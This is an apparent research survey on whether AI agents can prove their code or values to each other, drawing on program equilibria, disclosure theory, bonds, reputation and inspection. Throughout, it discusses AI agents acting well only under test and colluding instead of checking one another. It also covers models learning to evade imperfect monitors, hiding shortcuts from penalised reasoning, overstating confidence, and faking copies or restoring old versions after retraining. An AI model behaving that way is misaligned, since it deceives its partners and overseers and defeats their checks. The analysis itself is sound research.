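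This works because a player that changes its policy also changes the number its partner observes. But an agent that can act as it likes after learning how similar its partner is will still defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it considers only what its own choice causes, as *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) points out.

Measuring similarity doesn't help if a player can defect without looking any different. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can make its program take any action without changing what its partner observes, fixed programs can support only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. For two exploiters, that means mutual defection. Their example is a partner that sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs. The program can behave well on those inputs and differently on all others, so the tests deter exploitation only if the program can't distinguish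 them from real interactions.

Duclaux and colleagues model the cases between full access to a partner's code and no information about it. They represent a program's information as a set of probabilities for which program its partner has submitted. Each program has a caution level, and it cooperates only if the probability that its partner is one it would cooperate with reaches that level. The transparency level runs from 0, where a program gets no information about its partner's identity, to 1, where it gets the exact identity. They calculate the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight programs and simulate populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common.

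Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When similarity depended on the programs' behavior and the caution level was 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, this happened at a transparency of 0.14, or at 0.07 when similarity depended on the text of the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at full transparency.

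More transparency therefore increased both how much cooperation the programs could sustain and how much populations reached. The exceptions were a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where partly cooperative equilibria existed and populations cycled without settling. The exact thresholds may not mean much outside these eight small programs. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the opposite answer to that problem and still found full cooperation at high transparency, but without a single threshold. They regard such cooperation as a possible danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work might collude instead.

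### Good conduct without good values

If every agent in the running example submits FairBot, all of them get 3 and none learns anything about another's type. Reciprocators and exploiters submit the same program, so an agent that thought its partner had a 40% chance of being a reciprocator should still think so afterwards. That doesn't matter in this game, because the partner's program determines everything the partner can do.

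Code may reveal something about an agent's values if agents with different values would choose different programs. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, but an exploiter would rather defect against such a program and get 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. A reciprocator would prefer FairBot, since it gets 3 by cooperating with an unconditional cooperator and 2 by exploiting one. Submitting PrudentBot is therefore some evidence that an agent is an exploiter. Submitting FairBot is weaker evidence that an agent is a reciprocator, because an exploiter that expects to meet no unconditional cooperators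 loses nothing by choosing FairBot.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to test programs directly for a good disposition. The author calls a program "nice" if it won't try to exploit a partner that it believes will cooperate. The first test simulated the program against an unconditional cooperator. But a program can see which partner it is facing, so it can cooperate in the test and defect in the real game. The second test edited the program's code so that every simulation of the tester returned "cooperate", then checked whether the program could still defect. This test failed to recognise other programs that used the same test. Also, a program that it correctly identified as nice could still run out of time and defect. The author found no way around either of these problems.

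Verifying conduct is enough only if the players know in advance every action that matters. A proof that two agents' programs will exchange data doesn't cover what either agent later does with the data, unless the game includes those uses. When something happens that the programs don't cover, each agent again has to guess what the other wants.

An agent could instead submit its entire decision-making system, so that the code covers every later situation. Its partner would then need to predict how that system behaves in situations neither has imagined. A proof of good conduct in all of those situations would be nearly as informative as a proof of good values, and probably about as hard to find. Duclaux and colleagues' formal treatment of a few tiny programs already runs to about 159,000 lines of Lean, most written by language models.

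Even within a known game, a program's author has to decide what counts as cooperation. Oesterheld says that game theory gives no clear answer to how a program should treat a partner that cooperates 95% of the time. The problem is larger when agents must agree on terms, because an author who doesn't know what the partner values may write a program that demands too much. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* points out that, until recently, research on programs that read each other had mostly neglected the inefficiencies that such private information causes.

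## The case for disclosing private values only under agreed conditions

Binding contracts are enough in the running example, where only one bargain is possible. When agents also have to settle a price, they may miss a deal that would benefit both, even if they can sign any contract, because each has a reason to hide how much it wants the deal. They could avoid this by proving their values to each other, but an agent that does so may need protection from a partner that would exploit the knowledge.

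### Why binding contracts are not enough

Suppose one agent owns an hour of computer time and another wants to buy it. The hour is worth *s* to the seller and *b* to the buyer. Each agent knows only its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trading creates a gain of *b* − *s*, so they should trade whenever *b* is greater than *s*. If they traded in exactly those cases, the average gain would be 1/6, counting encounters without a trade as 0.

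Suppose a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium in which the seller asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for about 0.52, while a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss out on a gain of 0.2.

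With these strategies, the agents trade only if *b* − *s* is at least 1/4. The probability density of a positive difference *d* between the two values is 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64,

or about 84% of the possible 1/6. The agents complete only nine sixteenths of the trades worth making, but the ones they miss are the least valuable.

No other bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with a higher average gain in this example, as long as either agent can walk away. This follows from a general analysis that also yields the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can lie anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

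- The agents trade whenever the buyer values the object more.
- Neither agent gains by misreporting its value (incentive compatibility).
- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value (individual rationality).
- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem covers every possible contract because of the revelation principle. Given an equilibrium of any procedure, a coordinator could ask both agents for their values, work out what they would have done in that equilibrium, and do it for them. An agent that gained by lying to the coordinator would also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, which an equilibrium rules out. So it is enough to study procedures in which agents report honestly.

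A simple scheme shows why the conditions conflict. The buyer pays the seller's reported value, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither report affects the reporter's own price, so both agents can safely be honest. But each agent gains *b* − *s*, while the trade creates only *b* − *s* in total. An outside party has to supply the difference, which averages 1/6, as much as the trades are worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no scheme meeting the other conditions needs a smaller subsidy.

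The result depends on the range of possible values. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that when two owners hold different assets that complement each other, the gain from combining them can overcome the obstacle. Even when some of the possible gain is lost, the loss may be tolerable. In the computer-time example, a fixed price of 1/2 yields an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of the maximum, and neither agent has to guess what the other will do. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, prove that when both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to the distribution's mean always secures at least half the possible gain.

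Agents can make their commitments depend on each other's, but this gives them no way to check what a partner reports about its own values. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) characterises what agents with private information can achieve by such commitments, and the outcomes still have to be incentive compatible.

### When silence gives an agent away

Verifiable disclosure means revealing information in a form that an agent can withhold but not falsify. An agent with something to hide could still stay silent, but *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows why silence often fails to protect that agent.

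In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can state a minimum number of apples or say nothing, but cannot lie. A seller with 100 apples says so, because buyers then pay the most. Buyers can infer that a seller who doesn't claim 100 has at most 99, so a seller with 99 says so too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until buyers assume that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

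In the running example, suppose an agent that can prove its type meets a known reciprocator. If 40% of agents are reciprocators, the known reciprocator defects against an agent that proves nothing, and that agent gets 1. A reciprocator that proves its type gets 3, so every reciprocator does so, and any agent that proves nothing can be identified as an exploiter.

If 60% are reciprocators, the partner may be willing to cooperate with a silent agent. A reciprocator then gets 3 whether or not it proves its type, and exploiters can hide among the silent reciprocators. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that unravelling can stop like this when the receiver has only a few actions. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give an example in which a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller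 profits only if the buyer also takes an add-on, and the buyer does so only if the expected quality is at least 3/4. Every seller with a quality above 1/2 can prove that it is above 1/2 and disclose nothing more. The average quality in this group is 3/4, so the buyer takes the add-on, and the sellers with the highest quality have no reason to prove more.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly. If every number of apples is equally likely and labelling a box costs as much as ten apples, sellers with fewer than about 20 apples leave their boxes unlabelled, and buyers pay for about ten apples when they buy an unlabelled box.

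Buyers may also be unsure whether a silent seller could have disclosed anything. If half of all sellers have no way to label their boxes, those who can label stay silent when they have fewer than about 41 apples. Buyers pay for about 41 apples when a box is unlabelled, because many unlabelled boxes are quite full. An AI agent with bad values could likewise benefit from staying silent when some honest agents have no way to prove their values.

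Values may be much harder to prove than facts a third party can easily check, such as the number of apples in a box. Grossman contrasts such facts with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. That claim is too vague to verify, and a patient might need years of medical training to understand a precise account of the doctor's work.

### A proof that exposes a weakness

Disclosure can also fail because it reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example from a model of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and country 2 either accepts or fights for all of it. The following numbers are illustrative. Fighting reduces country 1's payoff by 0.2 and country 2's by 0.1. Country 2 has a 60% chance of winning if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so it can expect 0.5 from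 war if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that the army is strong.

An offer of 0.5 would satisfy either type and leave country 1 with 0.5. If country 1 offers 0.2 instead, a weak country accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 then gets 0.8 with probability 0.6 and an average of 0.2 from war with probability 0.4, which comes to 0.56. It therefore makes the low offer and risks a war that destroys 0.3. In general, the low offer is better for country 1 when the probability of a strong army is below

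(*p*ₛ − *p*ᵥ)/(*p*ₛ − *p*ᵥ + *c*₁ + *c*₂),

where *p*ₛ and *p*ᵥ are a strong and a weak country's chances of winning and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two countries' costs of war. Here the threshold is 0.5.

A strong country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 won't attack a site at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it will attack once it knows the right site. Suppose country 1 gains 0.05 from the attack and country 2 loses 0.1. A strong country that admits inspectors gets an offer of 0.5 and then suffers the attack, so it ends up with 0.4, which is less than it would get by keeping its secret and fighting.

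In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, country 2 discloses its type only if country 1 has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning.

| Arrangement | Country 1's average payoff | Strong country 2's payoff | Weak country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A strong country discloses without conditions | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
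| Disclosure under the agreement | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Everybody does better under the agreement than without disclosure. The agreement would fail if it relied on country 2's unverified claim about its strength, because a weak country would claim to be strong and get 0.6 instead of 0.3. Commitments of the kind Forges studied therefore cannot support the agreement.

If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, ordinary unravelling would be enough. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that AI agents may lack this option. An agent might have to share its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, which could expose ways to exploit it.

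The earlier version also shows that conditional disclosure can help agents that have no such weakness. In its example, two firms bid for a prize. The higher bidder wins, but both pay their bids. Each firm's private value for the prize, *v*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, each bids *v*²/2, and each expects a payoff of *v*²/2. If they proved their values under an agreement that the firm with the higher value would win with a token bid, each could expect nearly *v*². They would need proof because both would otherwise exaggerate their values.

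### What conditional disclosure can achieve

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise the war example in a folk theorem. Each agent submits a device that reads the other devices and controls both the agent's action and who sees its type. The agents also have a plan that specifies everyone's action for every combination of types. The agreed device follows these rules:

1. Show the owner's type to every agent that submitted the agreed device, and to nobody else.
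2. If everyone submitted the agreed device, carry out the owner's part of the plan for the types disclosed.
3. If one agent submitted a different device, join the others in punishing it, without showing it anyone's type.

Let *x*(*t*) be the payoff that an agent of type *t* expects from the plan, and *m*(*t*) the most it could expect while the others punish it. Submitting the agreed device is an equilibrium if *x*(*t*) ≥ *m*(*t*) for every agent and every type, because an agent that switches devices gets at most *m*(*t*). Economists call such payoffs interim individually rational, where "interim" means that each agent knows its own type but not the others'. The punishers don't know the deviator's type, so a single punishment has to deter every type. They keep their own types hidden because a deviator that knew the punishers' types might find a better response.

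DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that every equilibrium gives agents payoffs of this kind. An agent can always submit a device that ignores the others and takes whatever action serves it best, so no equilibrium can give it less than the punishment payoff.

Forges's theorem also requires incentive compatibility. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because their plan depends on types that agents have proved. A weak country may still prefer a strong country's terms, but it cannot get them by lying. In the computer-time example, the agents could disclose both values and trade halfway between them whenever *b* is greater than *s*. Neither could lose, and together they would gain the full 1/6.

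This folk theorem, like Tennenholtz's, also supports much worse plans, some of which rely on punishments that hurt the punisher. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters (2014) study agents that cannot commit to such punishments. In their model, any disagreement cancels the contracts, and each agent then acts in its own interest.

The war agreement would still hold after this change. Country 1 would get 0.56 by refusing instead of 0.58, and country 2 would do no better by refusing if country 1 assumed it was weak. But a plan that always gave each country half the territory would fail because country 1 would prefer ordinary bargaining. The original theorem allows this plan because country 2 could threaten to reject every offer.

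### Recognising a suitable device

The agreed device has the same weakness as a copy-checker, since it cooperates only with devices identical to itself. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, object more generally to theories that restrict the available contracts to get the desired outcome. Their own model lets players write any contract that a rich formal language can express, including contracts that refer to each other's text.

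This freedom still produces a folk theorem when players have no private information, but with private information the contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could arrange. A player's choice of contract can reveal its type, and a deviator can use that information when it responds to punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that this limit arises because the contracts disclose types unconditionally. They propose devices that withhold types from deviators. Because their theorem still requires these devices to match exactly, they also design a program that evaluates its partners by their behavior.

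Such a program could easily get stuck, because if each agent discloses only after confirming that the other will, both may wait forever. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulating program, which occasionally cooperates without checking. Their version decides separately whether to disclose and how to act, and usually simulates its partners making both decisions. If the simulated partners disclose their types and do their parts, it carries out the plan. Otherwise, it punishes them.

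All the programs receive the same random number at each level of simulation. When the number is below a small threshold ε at two successive levels, the simulated programs there disclose and cooperate without further checks. As in Oesterheld's design, each earlier level copies the result, so the real programs disclose their types and carry out the plan. The programs cannot detect which level they are on, so they cannot behave well only in simulations.

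An agent can still gain by cheating when a program skips its checks. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the average gain is at most *u*(1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. If *u* is 5 and ε is 1/100, the average gain is at most about 0.1. The program may also occasionally disclose its owner's type to an agent it then punishes.

A smaller ε again means deeper simulations. On average, it takes 110 levels to reach two successive numbers below ε when ε is 1/10, and 10,100 when ε is 1/100. The number of program calls grows exponentially with depth, so running the programs would be impractical unless they could reuse earlier results. DiGiovanni and Clifton think neural networks could learn parts of the procedure, but leave open how to build it with machine learning.

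### What the agents must already share

The theorem assumes that every agent can prove its exact type. For an AI agent, that could mean proving everything about its values that affects the bargain, and that the code it shares is the code that controls it. Sharing the code might also reveal the agent's values before its partner has agreed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating an agent's strategy code from its private data, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that releases only the agreed results. Whether such methods can work is a technical question.

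The agents must also start with the same estimates of how likely each type is, which economists call a common prior. They need these estimates only until they disclose their types, because each must decide before then whether to take part. An agent that is too optimistic about how it would fare under punishment may refuse a plan that, according to the theorem, it should accept.

The case also assumes that agents submit their devices simultaneously. If the buyer of computer time could commit first, it might offer to disclose its value only to a seller that accepts a price barely above the seller's own value. The seller would gain slightly by accepting, and the buyer would take nearly all the benefit. If both tried this, their devices would make incompatible demands.

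Even agents that submit their devices together need the same plan. In the war example, when country 2 is strong, any share between 0.5 and 0.8 would leave both countries better off than fighting. Two fair-minded developers could choose different shares, and then even programs that judge partners by what they do would treat each other as deviators. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that commitments may be implicit in a neural network's parameters, so agents trained separately might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

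The agreement also has to last as long as the information is useful. Country 1 will still know where the weak point is after the territorial dispute ends, so a promise that covers only the current dispute would leave country 2 exposed in the next one.

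## What could make a value signal costly for an AI

An agent that cannot prove its values could still signal them by accepting a cost that exploiters would refuse. In the running example, winning a known reciprocator's trust is worth 2 to a reciprocator and 4 to an exploiter, so the signal has to cost exploiters at least twice as much as it costs reciprocators. Spence's applicants differed in how hard they found education, but two AI agents with different values may run on nearly the same model and hardware. Few tasks would then be harder for one than for the other, and an exploiter could say the right words as easily as a reciprocator.

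### Why fluent declarations are weak evidence

A language model's description of its own values depends heavily on which descriptions its training rewarded. If developers reward every model for calling itself cooperative, models that prefer cooperation and models that cooperate only when observed will both learn to make that claim. Suppose 100 agents have had this training and 40 are reciprocators. A listener who knows this should put the chance that a given agent is a reciprocator at 40%, both before and after the agent calls itself cooperative.

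Baum (2026) argues from incentives, in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, that training can also widen the gap between what a model says and what it does. If a model earns reward for finishing tasks and loses some only when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule, breaking the rule may earn more reward on average. The model can then learn to explain the rule well when asked but get around it while working.

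Google measured a related effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the shortcuts did not become rarer. Signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. When Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

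This was a small run, and notes written before an answer are not a declaration to a partner. But a developer that penalises a model for voicing bad values could presumably get the same result, improving what the model says without improving what it does. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned that a model's stated reasoning may differ from its real reasoning even without such a penalty.

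An agent's conduct can also be ambiguous evidence of its values. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* examines models that try to get a good score instead of doing what the user wanted. A crude habit or an honest misreading of the request could explain this behavior. The investigation found that how much one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, did this depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability, so habit was not the whole explanation. An agent that meets the model only once, before a single deal, can't investigate it that way.

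### What happened when AI made a human signal cheap

In hiring, a signal that worked stopped being costly. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short tasks with a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the details of the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 price cut, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

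After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting whether a hired worker would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers the same site around April 2023, when it launched its own tool for writing proposals. The correlation between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the applicant fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers by 79%, although workers wrote only 17% of proposals with the tool. Employers gave somewhat more weight to reviews of past work, which are harder to fake. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the site's tool may not account for all of these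 changes. In two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models also made application letters less informative, and they improved weaker applicants' letters most.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who signal their ability through their output and can buy AI output that employers can't tell from their own. If workers can buy output but not sell it, there is an equilibrium in which employers still learn everyone's ability. But purchases by less able workers raise the standard, so the most able workers may have to work harder than they did before AI. If workers can also sell output and AI is abundant, the signal no longer depends on effort.

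*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a second kind of evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Able applicants rely on the trial first and use written work only when the trial is too short to deter imitators. But more supervision doesn't always help, because it can lead a company that sells AI assistance to switch from serving able applicants, who would have revealed their ability, to serving less able ones, who then blend in.

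Both models are about ability, and an able worker keeps some advantage over a less able one in a supervised trial. A reciprocator has no comparable advantage over an exploiter in describing good values, or in behaving well during a trial they both recognise as one. Value signals are therefore less likely to work than these models suggest, unless some other cost falls mainly on exploiters.

### Computation and sacrifice

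AI agents can avoid costs in ways that job applicants can't. Whoever runs an agent can copy it, give it a new identity or wipe its memory. The person or company the agent acts for (its principal) may also pay its bills.

| Candidate cost | Copying | Cheap new identities | Memory resets | A principal who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Copies can share a reusable result | Each identity pays again | No effect | The agent may feel no cost |
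| A payoff given up | One copy makes the sacrifice while others exploit | An exploiter that fails can try again | No effect after the sacrifice | The principal gives up the payoff |
| A bond | One bond may back many copies | Each identity needs a new bond | No effect, since a third party holds the money | The loss deters the principal, but perhaps not the agent |
| A reputation | A good record may cover copies with other aims | An exploiter can abandon a bad record | The agent may have no future to protect | The principal's reputation is at stake |
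| Retraining | The old version survives | The old version can return under a new name | No effect on trained values | The principal can reverse it |
| Inspection | One version passes and another meets the partner | A version that fails can try again | Inspectors lose evidence of past conduct | The principal risks exposing its secrets |

An agent could deliberately use up computation, for example by solving a hard puzzle that has no other use. Computer time costs the same whatever an agent's values are, so the expense cannot distinguish agents with different values. If the principal pays and the agent doesn't care about money, solving even a very expensive puzzle gives no information about the agent. It shows only that the principal expects to recover the expense, and a principal planning to exploit many victims might well expect that. Requiring a new puzzle for each partner would at least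 make it expensive to send the same false declaration to thousands of agents.

Giving money away has the same weakness. Passing up a chance to exploit somebody is more promising because a reciprocator doesn't want the chance. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates in a trial game whose payoffs are *k* times those of the running example. An exploiter that also cooperates gives up 2*k*, whereas a reciprocator gives up nothing. But an exploiter that passes the trial gains 4 in the real game, so it will cooperate in the trial unless *k* is above 2, and the partner would then have to risk more in the trial than in the real game.

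A partner could avoid that risk by looking at how the agent treated others when the stakes were high. The partner would then need to know that it was dealing with the same agent, and that other copies of the agent hadn't been exploiting people elsewhere.

### What a bond can do

A bond works like the fine for false declarations, except that the agent gives the money to a third party in advance and loses it if an investigator later judges the agent to be an exploiter. If the investigator catches half of all lies, a bond of 8 costs a lying exploiter 4 on average, which removes its gain. A reciprocator still gains from the declaration if the investigator wrongly penalises it less than a quarter of the time, because its average loss is then below 2.

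The table shows the smallest bond that deters exploiters at different detection rates. The last column assumes that the investigator wrongly penalises 4% of reciprocators.

| Lies caught | Bond needed | Highest error rate that reciprocators will accept | Reciprocator's average gain at a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 50% | 1.84 |
| 50% | 8 | 25% | 1.68 |
| 10% | 40 | 5% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 400 | 0.5% | −14 |

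A larger bond can't make up for an investigator's poor judgement, because raising the bond from 8 to 16 halves the error rate that reciprocators will accept. The bond works only if the investigator can tell the types apart, so that posting it costs reciprocators less on average than it costs other types.

Investigation works better when the verdict arrives before the partner acts, because an exploiter that fails also loses the chance to exploit. A bond of 4 is then enough if half of lies are caught, and reciprocators will accept an error rate of up to a third.

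A bond still works well when an agent takes a new identity or has its memory reset, but copying is a problem. If one bond of 8 backs ten copies that deal with ten partners at once, exploiters can gain 40 and lose at most 8. The bond therefore has to grow with the number of partners. Detection may also get worse over time, because further training can, Baum argues, make a model better at evading its monitor. If the share of lies caught fell from 50% to 25%, a bond of 8 would recover, on average, only 2 of the exploiter's gain of 4.

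The money for a bond will usually belong to the agent's principal, and an agent with its own aims may not care whether its principal loses 8. The principal does care, so it has a reason to examine the agent before posting the bond.

### Checking stated reasons

It may be easier to check an agent's reasons for one action than its values in general. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* with two agents built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One plays a trader who proposes a trade, and the other plays a risk manager who accepts or rejects it. The trader can attach a sentence or two of explanation and up to four claims in a fixed format, such as whether it is hedging or speculating and whether the risk is within the limit. The risk manager audits some proposals by comparing their claims with the facts.

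If an unsound trade is worth *V* to the trader when it goes through, and getting caught costs *L*, then lying stops paying when the chance of detection *p* satisfies

*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*,

assuming that lies and honest claims take equal effort to write. With *V* = 1 and *L* = 2, the trader must expect to get caught at least a third of the time.

Without claims, the risk manager approved at most about 9% of sound but borderline trades. With claims, it approved more than 96%, and fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the limits. Much of the difference in approvals comes from the design, because the risk manager's rules required it to reject borderline trades that came without claims.

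Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits for the trader's good behaviour, but their own inequality casts doubt on this. When they varied the incentives, the risk manager audited only 30% of proposals, so the chance of detection was at most 30%, slightly too low to deter lying in the basic setting and far below the two thirds needed when they raised *V* to 2 and lowered *L* to 1. Yet unsound trades made up only 0.2% and 0.4% of approvals, and they were also rare when there were no audits. GPT-4.1 may simply have been disinclined to lie in this format.

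The audits never made mistakes, and they could check the trader's intention only because the simulation had assigned it one. Nobody has a comparable record of a real agent's values. Bańka and Chudziak also didn't test free text without the structured claims, so the experiment can't show how much the structure added.

### Reputation and lasting identity

If an agent has a reputation to lose, cheating makes future partners less willing to cooperate with it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which a donor can give up *c* to provide a larger benefit *b* to a recipient. Each agent alternates between the two roles and never meets the same partner twice. If the game has a known last round, selfish agents never give, because nobody has a reason to give in that round and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier one. They also never give if only the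 donor and recipient learn whether the donor gave.

Cooperation can last if agents' past actions are on public record and the interaction has no known end. A donor that refuses to give saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round, so giving is worthwhile if the donor's discount factor is at least *c*/*b*. Gossip can replace the public record if recipients report truthfully. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, for instance if everyone ignores the gossip.

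Zhu and colleagues then tested gossip among agents built on eight language models. A witness to each action described it to the whole group in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation rose, and the group gradually shut out persistent defectors. Agents could also discount some false gossip by comparing it with their own experience.

All these agents had instructions to pursue their own long-term interest. The models with stronger reasoning gave only when a reputation made giving worthwhile. A good reputation in such a group is evidence that an agent expects to benefit from cooperating. It is poor evidence of what the agent would do if it could cheat unseen, which was also the trouble with Posner's signals of patience.

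A bad record must also follow the agent that earned it. In the running example, an exploiter with a discount factor of 3/4 gets a total of 12 by cooperating in every round. If it can take a new name after each betrayal and partners trust newcomers, it gets 5 every round, for a total of 20. Partners could respond by defecting against each newcomer for its first few rounds. With one such round, repeated betrayal still gives the exploiter about 13.1, but with two it gives only 10.9, so the exploiter prefers to cooperate. Honest newcomers have to go through the same two rounds, which lowers their total from 12 to 8.5.

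An agent whose memory resets when its task ends has no later rounds to protect, unless it cares about its principal or about later copies of itself. Partners might treat all copies of a model as one agent, so that a betrayal by any copy hurts the rest. This would strongly deter betrayal if the copies cared about each other. But copies can work for principals with opposite aims, so one copy's good record may be a poor guide to another's behaviour.

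The party with a lasting reputation may be the developer or the principal. An article in Knowledge at Wharton argues that letters of recommendation keep their value even when AI helps write them, because the signer has a reputation to lose. A developer could vouch for an agent in the same way, but only if it knew the agent's values.

Even a lasting identity doesn't guarantee honesty. In Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti's *The Confidence Game* (2026), an AI agent reports high or low confidence that it can do a task, and a user decides whether to pay it to try. Some agents are always honest, and others want only the fee. In the two-round version, the agents that want only the fee are never fully honest in equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck when a confident one failed, so an agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation for honesty.

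Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this kind of reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegating tasks, and that most of that loss would remain even if users fully understood how the model reports.

### Retraining and inspection

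An agent could let a neutral party train it to have a reciprocator's values. An exploiter might agree to this, since visibly changing its values can serve even its old ones. That does no harm if the training works. However, the exploiter's principal can keep a copy of the old version and restore it once the partner has agreed to cooperate. For the cost of a training run, the principal again has an agent that can get a payoff of 5. Training may also fail in a way that is hard to notice. As Baum points out, a model that can tell when it is in alignment training may learn to follow the rules only during that training.

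Openness to inspection burdens exploiters more directly because they have more to fear from an accurate verdict. Inspection can help even if failing carries no penalty. Suppose inspectors catch half of all exploiters and wrongly fail 10% of reciprocators. In the population with 40% reciprocators, 36 reciprocators and 30 exploiters pass out of every 100 agents. An agent that passes therefore has about a 55% chance of being a reciprocator, which is just enough for a known reciprocator to cooperate with it.

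A single retry undoes this. If agents that fail can return under a new name, and the second verdict is independent of the first, about 40 reciprocators and 45 exploiters eventually pass. The probability that an agent that passed is a reciprocator falls to 47%, and the partner should defect. Inspectors therefore need to recognise agents they have already failed. The partner also needs evidence, such as a signed statement from the hardware, that it is dealing with the version that passed.

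## Whether an agent can prove what code it runs and what it wants

A partner that has read an agent's program still needs to know that this program makes the agent's decisions. An exploiter has good reason to show FairBot but run a program that always defects, because a partner that trusts what it reads will cooperate, giving the exploiter a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

An agent may want to prove which program it runs, how that program will act, or what it values. Engineers have working methods for proving which program is running, under some assumptions. The same methods give much weaker evidence of how the program will act, and weaker evidence still of what the agent values.

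### The true-copy problem

Clifton hoped that advanced AIs could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies. The inspector would need a way to tell a true copy from a fake. Researchers who study shared-code games rarely address this problem, because their models assume that each player reads the code that will run. Very capable AIs might find new ways to check copies, but they could just as well find new ways to fake them.

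The forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* includes one possible test. The inspector runs a purported copy of an agent on its own hardware, uses it to predict what the real agent will do, and checks whether the predictions are correct. A fake copy passes if it behaves like the real agent everywhere except in the one deal that matters.

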